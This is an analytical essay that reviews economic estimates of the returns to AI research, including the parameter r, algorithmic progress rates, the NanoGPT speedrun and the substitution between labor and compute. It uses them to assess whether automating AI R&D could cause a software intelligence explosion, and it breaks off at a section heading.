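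Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If research effort has grown at a constant rate for a long time, that total grows at the same rate, so this definition gives the same r as dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

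Eth and Davidson first estimated how fast software is improving. Epoch AI had estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that fall. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two and assumed that efficiency doubles every 6 months in both training and running models.

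For the growth of research effort, they relied mainly on Erdil and colleagues' result for image recognition, an r of 1.4. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that the value for language models was at least as high. They also made a rough comparison for algorithms of all kinds, in which the median type became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or around 7 percent a year. Together, these rates give an r of 4, but most programmers do no research on algorithms, so their number may be a poor guide to research effort.

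Eth and Davidson then adjusted for progress that these figures omit. Developers improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was between 1 and 4, which they reduced to between 0.5 and 2 for a period in which the supply of computing power, including compute for experiments, stops growing.

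The result depends on the adjustments, which are judgments. The starting value of 1.4 is so close to the threshold that any one of them could move r across it or well away from it.

### How fast AI software improves

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress, the annual growth of algorithmic efficiency, are mostly higher than those available to Eth and Davidson. In 2024 Anson Ho, one of Erdil's co-authors, and colleagues estimated it at threefold a year for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Their interval has since widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5-fold a year for all of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho raised his best guess to tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

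MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure. It estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls. This may be much faster than progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can train on the output of the model that had the capability first.

Running costs are a separate question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year, after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

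Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold figure in a new estimate of r in September 2026. Their measure of research effort combines staff and experimental compute, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff numbers at the leading companies had grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The companies do not publish the spending shares, but if staff and computing power both roughly triple each year, the average is about threefold whatever the shares are. Software and research effort then grow at the same rate, so r is 1.

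This calculation leaves out most of the research that AI systems now do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power spent running coding systems internally rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Counting that work would raise the measured growth in research effort, which would lower the estimate of r unless software progress had sped up to match.

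The table shows how r changes with the rate of progress when the growth of research effort stays fixed. It uses both ends of the range for staff growth.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
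| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60-fold | 5.9 | 3.7 |

Ho wrote that replacing threefold with tenfold progress should raise r "several-fold". In this calculation r only about doubles, because it depends on the number of doublings a year, which rises from about 1.6 to 3.3. r still varies widely across Ho's range of 2- to 50-fold progress, from 0.6 to 3.6 if research effort triples each year.

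The rates are uncertain partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. The 2024 estimate also relies on the assumption that every company had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Ho finds his own estimate of tenfold annual progress puzzling. It implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data account for part of the gain. Another part may come from a few inventions that help large models more than small ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design at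 a small scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger.

If inventions work this way, measured efficiency rises whenever developers train bigger models, even if nobody discovers anything new. Dividing the growth in measured efficiency by the growth in research effort then overestimates r. Ho therefore came to consider a software-driven explosion less likely, even though he raised his estimate of the speed of progress.

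### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. It began in May 2024 with a time of about 45 minutes, and by April 2026 contestants had cut the time to under 2 minutes. Every record comes with its code, so researchers can try to match each gain to the work behind it.

In a July study, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how many hours the contestants had worked. Its researchers asked two leading contestants how long they had spent on six of their records, and the answers came to about 14 hours for each 1 percent improvement. They also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates were too low for the six known cases, so the researchers raised all its estimates by 58 percent. They estimated that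 the contestants had worked about 1,650 hours in total, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

From January 2025 on, each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. This cost stayed about the same while training speed doubled. If β were 1, the cost would have doubled too. METR's researchers infer that β was close to 0 over this range, but they doubt it would stay there over a wider range.

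The data are too noisy for us to learn much about β. In the six records that the contestants described, the time per 1 percent improvement ranged from about 4 to 53 hours, and differences that large could easily obscure a moderate rise in difficulty. The estimates for individual records also leave out around 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking about and discussing ideas.

Before 2025, a 1 percent improvement had cost only about $200. An earlier study by METR (2026) helps to explain the difference by dividing the 31-fold gain in speed up to March 2026 according to where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from published work or existing software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Nearly all of the inventions came after the first 20 records. METR estimates that inventions took about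 eight times as much work per 1 percent improvement as borrowed techniques. Contestants used up the ready-made ideas first, and the total excludes the hours other researchers had spent on those ideas.

Those missing hours make it impossible to calculate a reliable r. After January 2025, cumulative spending rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, or 2.3 doublings, while speed rose 2.3-fold, or 1.2 doublings. Under Eth and Davidson's definition, that gives an r of about 0.5. But if the published research behind the early records was worth $1 million, cumulative effort would have grown by only about 19 percent, and r would be almost 5.

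Progress at this small scale has also been slower than most estimates for large models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year since 2019 with the same training data, and about 2.2-fold with better data. This is consistent with Ho's suggestion that some inventions help large models more than small ones.

In the July study, METR also gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found real gains of about 1.5 and 1 percent. They did at least as well as human contestants would have on budgets of up to about $3,300 and $2,300 respectively, but worse on larger ones. The agents spent much of the money on experiments that a better setup might have avoided. Still, returns diminished faster for them than for people, so an r estimated from human research could be too high for research by AI systems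 of that generation.

### Software compared with other fields

Eth and Davidson also cite Davidson's earlier estimates for hardware, in which the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both estimates may be too high.

Most estimates for software fall between those for the whole economy and those for chips. The table lists all of them in roughly descending order, but a doubling in one row may be a very different achievement from a doubling in another.

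| Field | r | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, cost | 7 | Not given | Cumulative research spending |
| Chips, transistor density | 5 | 4.6–7, depending on the companies counted | Growth rates |
| GPUs, cost of computing | 5 | Not given | Cumulative research spending |
| **SAT solvers** | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Bayesian, one observation |
| **AI software, Eth and Davidson** | 1–4 | 0.5–2 with fixed computing power | Judgment based on several fields |
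| **Reinforcement learning** | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Bayesian, one observation |
| **Image recognition** | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Bayesian, one observation |
| **Linear programming** | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Bayesian, one observation |
| **Language models, Cunningham and colleagues** | 1 | About 2 if progress is tenfold a year | Growth rates |
| **Computer chess** | 0.8 | 0.7–1.0 (one standard error) | Full equation, 255 observations |
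| Listed US firms | 0.6–1.1 | Depends on the measure of output | From β, with λ set to 1 |
| Cotton, narrow research | 0.4 | Not defined for broad research | From β, with λ set to 1 |
| US economy | 0.3 | 0.25 when fitted to annual data | From β, with λ set to 1 |
| Wheat, soybeans and corn | 0.14–0.27 | Depends on the crop and definition of research | From β, with λ set to 1 |

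## What counts as a doubling in each field

Comparing an r of 5 for chips with an r of 0.14 for corn assumes that doubling transistor density and doubling yield are equal amounts of progress, which may not be true. The value of r depends on the unit used to measure the technology, and forecasting AI research requires one particular unit.

### How the unit changes r

If research effort doubles while a technology's level, A, rises from 1 to 2, then r is 1. An economist who measures the same technology by A² finds a rise from 1 to 4, which is two doublings, and so gets an r of 2.

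Engineers can measure progress in chips by the width of a transistor or by density, the number of transistors per square millimeter. Halving the width increases density fourfold, or two doublings, so an r of 5 for density is an r of 2.5 for width.

In general, if the new measure is B = A^m, B grows m times as fast as A. The idea production function becomes

growth rate of B = m · c · S^λ · B^(−β/m)

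The diminishing-returns exponent is now β/m instead of β, so r is m times as large. The duplication exponent λ stays the same.

The annual decline in research productivity is also the same under either measure. If B always grows twice as fast as A, then B's growth rate halves whenever A's does. Bloom and colleagues could therefore find that chip research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year without deciding whether density or width was the better measure, but anyone who converts their data into an r has to choose one.

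### Chips, crops and chess in other units

People buy chips for what the chips can do, and that usefulness has probably grown more slowly than the number of transistors. If usefulness rises with the square root of density, r is 2.5. If it rises with the fifth root, so that each doubling of density makes a chip only 15 percent more useful, r is 1.

When growth is steady, r is above 1 if the chosen measure rose by a larger factor than research effort did. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research effort rose 18-fold and chip density rose about 3 million-fold. If we measure usefulness instead of density, r is above 1 if a 2014 chip was more than 18 times as useful as a 1971 chip. It would be 1.6 if usefulness rose a hundredfold and 4.8 if it rose a millionfold.

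Total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry attempts to measure something closer to economic value. Using the narrow definition of chip research, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by 3.2 percent a year when measured by total factor productivity and by 4.8 percent a year when measured by density. The two rates would be equal if industry productivity were a fixed power of density. Slightly different periods may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that no single exponent converts one measure into the other.

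The low r for corn is harder to change by choosing another unit. With narrowly defined research, β is 7.2, so r would reach 1 only if a doubling of yield counted as a roughly 150-fold improvement. Twice as much corn per acre is probably not 150 times as good for any purpose.

The choice of unit can also change whether returns look constant. Suppose a field yields 100 bushels and the farmer spends the equivalent of 60 on seed, fuel and labor, leaving a surplus of 40. If the yield doubles at the same cost, the surplus rises to 140, or 1.8 doublings. A second doubling of yield raises the surplus to 340, only 1.3 doublings. Returns that are constant in bushels would be falling when measured by surplus.

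Percentage growth in Elo ratings is not a valid measure of progress in chess, because only differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all predicted results unchanged but would change every percentage growth rate. A rise from 3,000 to 3,600 points is growth of 20 percent, but on the shifted scale the same rise is from 4,000 to 4,600, or 15 percent.

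This is why Erdil and colleagues converted ratings into computing power saved, with each doubling equal to about 99 points. A gain of 600 points is then about six doublings of efficiency, compared with about a quarter of a doubling on the unshifted rating scale. They recommend choosing a measure that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. This rules out the raw rating if ratings rise by a constant number of points per year. But it gives no reason to choose A over A², because if one grows exponentially, so does the other.

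Their r of 0.83 for chess therefore depends on the figure of 99 points. If the right number were 70, the same gains in rating would represent more doublings of efficiency, and r would be about 1.2. Measuring progress by the odds of winning, which double about every 120 points, would give an r of about 0.7.

### The unit for AI research

The threshold of 1 applies only if doubling the technology doubles research effort, which determines what counts as a doubling for AI. Software has doubled when the same computers supply twice as much effective research effort, either because they can run twice as many AI researchers or because the AI researchers are better. If A measures software in this way, A² is the wrong measure, because research effort rises by only half a doubling each time A² doubles. Using A² would double r, but it would also raise the threshold from 1 to 2.

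Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count software as having doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same computers. They also count an improvement in the AI's ability as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies would.

No measure of crops or drugs meets the condition. Doubling corn yields gives farmers twice as much corn, but it does not give seed companies twice as many plant breeders. Similarly, a new heart drug does not add researchers to look for the next one. No exponent converts bushels or drug approvals into research effort, so the r of 0.14 for corn cannot be converted into the unit that AI forecasts need.

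Chips come closer, because twice as much computing per dollar can run twice as many AI researchers. Estimates of r based on the cost of computing are therefore in roughly the right unit for a future in which AI systems design chips, but they do not give a value of r for software.

We can learn more from other fields about the shape of diminishing returns than about the value of r. If r holds steady for decades when we measure chips by density, it also holds steady when we measure them by width, but at half the value. Estimates of λ do not depend on the unit of output either. This holds only for measures that are powers of each other. The farmer's surplus is not a power of yield, which is why it showed falling returns where yield did not.

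### Converting training efficiency into research effort

Even estimates from AI need a conversion, because most measure the computing power required to train a model. Davidson and Houlden start from Erdil and colleagues' r of about 1.4 for image recognition, then ask how much more research effort a developer gets when training efficiency doubles.

Part of the gain from better training methods is that they often achieve the same performance with a smaller model, which takes less computing power to run. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of training efficiency allows half a doubling in the number of copies. The developer can also use the savings to train a more capable model, which gets more research done with each unit of computing power.

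Small machine-learning experiments suggest that these two effects together equal about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

They also calculate r without counting gains in capability, because they consider that part of the conversion speculative. A fourfold gain in training efficiency then makes a model two to four times as efficient to run, so r falls to between 0.7 and 1.4. They settle on about 1, or 1 to 2 after including techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, such as removing unneeded parameters. The same record of progress in image recognition therefore implies an r of 2.8 or about 1, depending on how much a more capable AI researcher is assumed to contribute.

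Training efficiency can be measured in more than one way. Erdil and colleagues call it a latent variable, meaning that researchers infer it from a model instead of observing it. An innovation may save more computing power in large systems than in small ones, or on a narrow test than on a broad one, but the estimate summarizes these different savings in a single number.

For image recognition, Epoch AI's statistical model gave a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI measured the fall in computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, and found a doubling time of 16 months. The number of authors in the field doubled every 13 months, so r is 1.4 with the shorter doubling time and 0.8 with the longer one. Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap to growth in computing hardware, which let researchers find methods that work only at larger scales.

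### Thorstad's objection about intelligence and computing power

Thorstad objects that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. His objection rests partly on the linear rise of chess and Go ratings, and it too depends on the choice of unit. He invites anyone who disagrees to supply a measure that has grown exponentially. He also cites scaling laws, the formulas that relate an AI model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. In the leading versions, performance improves less than proportionally as these inputs grow.

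The evidence from ratings is weaker than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds rise exponentially. Thorstad could answer that the odds of winning at chess are not intelligence either. He asks believers in an intelligence explosion to say what they mean by intelligence, and why more of it should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI.

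This second demand is a reason to use research effort as the unit. Thorstad himself distinguishes intelligence from design ability when he criticizes Chalmers, noting that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers. A forecast of AI research only has to consider design ability, so it doesn't need a definition of general intelligence.

The objection still has some force when we measure doublings in research effort. Suppose better training methods make AI researchers cheaper to run but no more capable. Doubling training efficiency then increases research effort by only half a doubling. If r is 1.4, multiplying it by one half gives 0.7, which is below 1, so progress slows.

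Progress would speed up if greater ability added another 0.2 doublings of effort. An AI researcher's output would only need to grow with about the fifth root of the computing power used to train it, which is much slower than proportional growth. Progress could therefore accelerate even if Thorstad is right that intelligence lags far behind computing power. Davidson and Houlden's conversion gives 1.2 to 2 doublings from ability, far more than the 0.2 needed, but it rests on little evidence.

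### The condition of Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues separate the steps between better algorithms and more research. Their condition for acceleration without growth in outside inputs is

returns to research × effort response × capability response > 1

- The returns to research are r, with technology measured by algorithmic efficiency.
- The effort response is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent.
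- The capability response is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

The condition follows from the effects of a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, A. With research effort fixed, the absolute rate of improvement, dA/dt, changes by 1 − β percent. The rise in A also increases capabilities and therefore research effort, which adds λ × effort response × capability response percent. Percentage growth speeds up if dA/dt rises by more than 1 percent in total, which requires

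λ × effort response × capability response > β

Dividing both sides by β gives the condition.

The scale for capabilities cancels out. If a new scale makes capabilities rise twice as much for each gain in efficiency, research effort rises half as much for each gain in capabilities, and the product of the two is unchanged. One can therefore use the condition without answering Thorstad's question about how intelligent AI systems have become. The scale only has to track the abilities that matter for research.

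Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combine into a single quantity of research effort. This lets them use an r estimated from mostly human research to predict what AI researchers would achieve.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use their estimate of 1 for the returns to research. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and treat each point as the same proportional gain. The capability response is then 6.5, which means that doubling training compute, or an equivalent gain in efficiency, adds about 4.5 points.

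The threshold of 15 percent more research effort per point comes from dividing 1 by 6.5, which gives about 0.15. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of algorithmic efficiency roughly double research effort. If r is 1, AI software needs that doubling of effort to sustain its own rate of growth.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. Early studies had not clearly shown that engineers benefited. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

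The 9 percent is generous because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because engineers' work is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor accounts for the same share of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, smaller than the fourfold gain assumed here.

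But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effort response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out that AI development will soon cross the threshold.

The threshold is also sensitive to r. At Ho's tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed it, but the 3 percent estimate would not. Counting the research that AI systems now do would probably lower r and raise the threshold.

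### How effort responds to capabilities

The effort response is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it. Survey respondents report how much AI helps, but the condition depends on the gain from one additional unit of capability. A randomized trial could measure that gain by giving some researchers a more capable model than others.

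An indirect method uses companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective number of AI researchers as K · C^γ, where K is the computing power that runs them, C is their capability and γ (gamma) is how much capability counts relative to numbers. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1 percent increase in this effective number raises total research effort by s percent, where s is the fraction of research spending that goes to AI researchers. The effort response is then γ · s.

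Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer estimated γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. To reach an effort response of 0.15, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. The actual share is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experimental compute.

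If a company spent nearly its whole budget on running AI researchers, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by about one to two doublings through greater capability alone. This is close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 to 2. But the studies behind γ used different tasks and older models, and a company that needs compute for experiments could never spend its whole budget this way.

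### Whether better algorithms work like more computing power

Cunningham and colleagues consider the capability response the best measured of the three. They estimate it from how index scores vary with training compute, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. That assumption fails if better algorithms help only in larger training runs. They cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small scale.

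In an extreme case, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. If training compute stopped growing, capabilities would then level off, no matter how many new algorithms AI researchers invented. But developers may have designed algorithms for large training runs because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

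The basic condition also leaves out part of the gain from better software, because it counts AI researchers becoming more capable but not needing less compute to run. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a separate feedback loop for running efficiency. The strengths of the two loops add up, so together they could exceed the threshold even if neither does alone. They think the additional loop is currently weak, since METR's agents gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars on the NanoGPT speedrun.

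### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI system might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow capabilities" and those that raise economic output "broad capabilities". The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate depends only on narrow capabilities.

Narrow capabilities may improve faster because their results are easy to check. A developer can measure within hours whether a new program trains a small model faster, and the AI can learn from the result. It takes longer to find out whether a business plan was good, and there are fewer examples to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. Progress in software, mathematics and games could speed up while the rest of the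 economy changed much more slowly.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, they must keep improving as algorithms improve. If each gain in efficiency adds less to them than the last, for example because the AI lacks data about practical work, the feedback has to be stronger for them to accelerate. AI researchers may help remove that obstacle, for instance by finding methods that learn from far fewer examples.

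The distinction affects the calibration because the Epoch index covers a wide range of tests. If AI systems improve faster at research than at the average test, a point on the index will correspond to a larger gain in research effort than it did before. The 9 percent estimate would then be too low for later models, even if the surveys behind it were accurate.

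## What counts as research effort in each field

The value of r also depends on how one measures research effort. For chips and crops, Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, including equipment. Most estimates for software count people, such as those who wrote papers, and leave out the computers they used.

In a software-only takeoff, AI systems improve software while the supply of chips stays fixed, so AI labor multiplies without an increase in experimental compute. None of the historical records covers such a period, because the number of researchers and the amount of equipment grew together in all of these fields.

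### The return to labor alone

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency, number of researchers and experimental compute all triple every year. Efficiency then doubles each time researchers, compute, or the two combined double, so r is 1 whichever of these we count as research effort. But a company that tripled only its researchers would make less progress, because some of the progress in this example came from the extra compute.

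The return to labor alone equals r, the return to labor and compute combined, multiplied by labor's share of research effort. If salaries make up a third of an efficiently divided research budget and compute makes up the rest, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent. If r is 1, the return to labor alone is then about 0.33. If salaries make up half the budget, it is 0.5. A software-only takeoff speeds up only if the return to labor is above 1, so with a labor share of one third, r would have to exceed 3.

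In practice the inputs grow at different rates, so the choice of measure also changes r. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compiled figures for OpenAI from late 2022 on. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59 percent of the total. Counting only research staff and making other adjustments raises this share to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill settled on a compute share of two thirds.

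| Measure of research effort at OpenAI | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
| Computing power only | 3.7-fold | 0.85 |
| Both, weighted by spending | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |
| Return to labor alone, with compute fixed | – | 0.3 |

The same company's records therefore give a value well above the threshold of 1 or far below it. The figure of 1.3 is based only on staff, although growing computing power also contributed to the progress. Estimates based on numbers of authors have the same problem, so Eth and Davidson halved their r for a period of fixed computing power.

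### Substitutes and complements

Multiplying r by labor's share assumes that the share stays constant no matter how many AI researchers a company adds. Whether it stays constant depends on how well labor can replace compute.

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A company short of computing power, for example, could use more researchers to design each experiment more carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them and learn more from small trials. The inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. If every idea eventually needs a test in a large training run, extra researchers will end up waiting for the computers.

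Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs uses σ percent more compute per researcher. Values above 1 indicate substitutes, and values below 1 complements. A common equation for research effort with a constant σ is

S = [a · E^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

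Here E is experimental compute, L is labor and a is the weight on compute. If σ is 1, the equation becomes S = E^a · L^(1−a), and labor's share stays at 1−a. The table shows how much research effort grows when labor multiplies and compute stays fixed, with a weight of two thirds on compute.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | 1 million times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
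| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 126 | 112,000 |

Growiec and colleagues estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 for American research workers and their equipment. At 0.7, adding labor alone can raise research effort at most about 2.6-fold, and at 0.8, about fivefold. Software progress could still speed up by that much when AI systems took over the research, but adding more AI researchers could not keep it accelerating.

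Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for explosive growth in software with fixed computing power. In terms of β and r, they are:

| Relation between labor and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Intermediate case (σ equal to 1) | r × labor's share above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0 |

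The usual threshold of 1 therefore applies only if labor and compute are substitutes. If they are complements, progress could accelerate only if it would also accelerate with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, labor and compute are probably substitutes.

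The companies responded strongly. In the first specification, which treats raw computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). That would make the two close substitutes, and software progress could accelerate if r were above 1.

But researchers may need experiments near the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing. The second specification therefore counts the near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. These experiments became more expensive even as computing got cheaper, because models grew so fast. Companies nonetheless spent a falling share of their budgets on wages. When a company devotes more of its budget to an input whose relative price is rising, the inputs look like complements. The estimate of σ is now −0.10 (standard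 error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

Researchers could relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments by learning as much from smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size taught them as much, they could run a thousand times as many. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, they could escape the bottleneck even if the second specification is right. Better algorithms would not relieve the shortage, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more efficient in the same proportion.

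The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Given a company's training compute, the second estimate then reflects only whether the company employed fewer people when wages were high relative to computing prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

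The one-third ratio may be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90 percent. The error doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The first specification has better data but fails a check. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to about zero. Both specifications also use total headcount, including sales and support staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

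### Algorithms that need large training runs

Compute may also limit software progress because some algorithms save a larger fraction of computing power in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

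The researchers began with a small transformer and replaced modern components with older ones, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and models that use only some of their parts at a time brings the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

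Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to the transformer. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and its effect also grows with scale. Including the improvements that help equally at every scale, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of it.

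Ho and colleagues considered this possibility in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Their statistical analysis suggested that inventions had hardly changed how steeply performance improves with scale, so they left the effect out. But they used published language models, and newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms and scale. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training the models themselves.

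The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the notable models of 2023, so a small error in the measured trend would change the extrapolated result a great deal. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and have given LSTMs much less attention, so the gap between the two might be smaller if both were tuned equally carefully.

If the finding holds, Ho was right to suspect that measured efficiency can rise merely because training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large transformers can appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

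The effect on r is large. If research effort triples each year, the total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, implies an r of 0.7. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold in ten years, which implies an r of 0.3. The somewhat higher rates that Cunningham and colleagues quote give 0.8 and 0.4. None of these values quite fits a software-only takeoff, which would start with large training runs already possible. Growth in scale would stop adding to the gains from old inventions, but a new invention could still bring a large gain at the existing scale, as the transformer did in 2017. It is hard to tell how often that would happen, because one invention accounts for 72 percent of the progress on record.

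A shortage of compute could also prevent researchers from recognizing a useful new method. If the method's advantage appears only in large runs, it may look no better than the existing method in a small test, or even worse. This is a reason to expect labor and experimental compute to be complements.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers sought such algorithms because compute was growing, and could look for others if it stopped growing. There is some evidence that progress at a fixed, small scale can be fast. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives lower estimates, and people working at small scale could borrow ideas from companies with far more compute. In a takeoff with fixed compute, AI researchers could not count on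 new ideas from larger experiments elsewhere.

### Experiments that could settle the question

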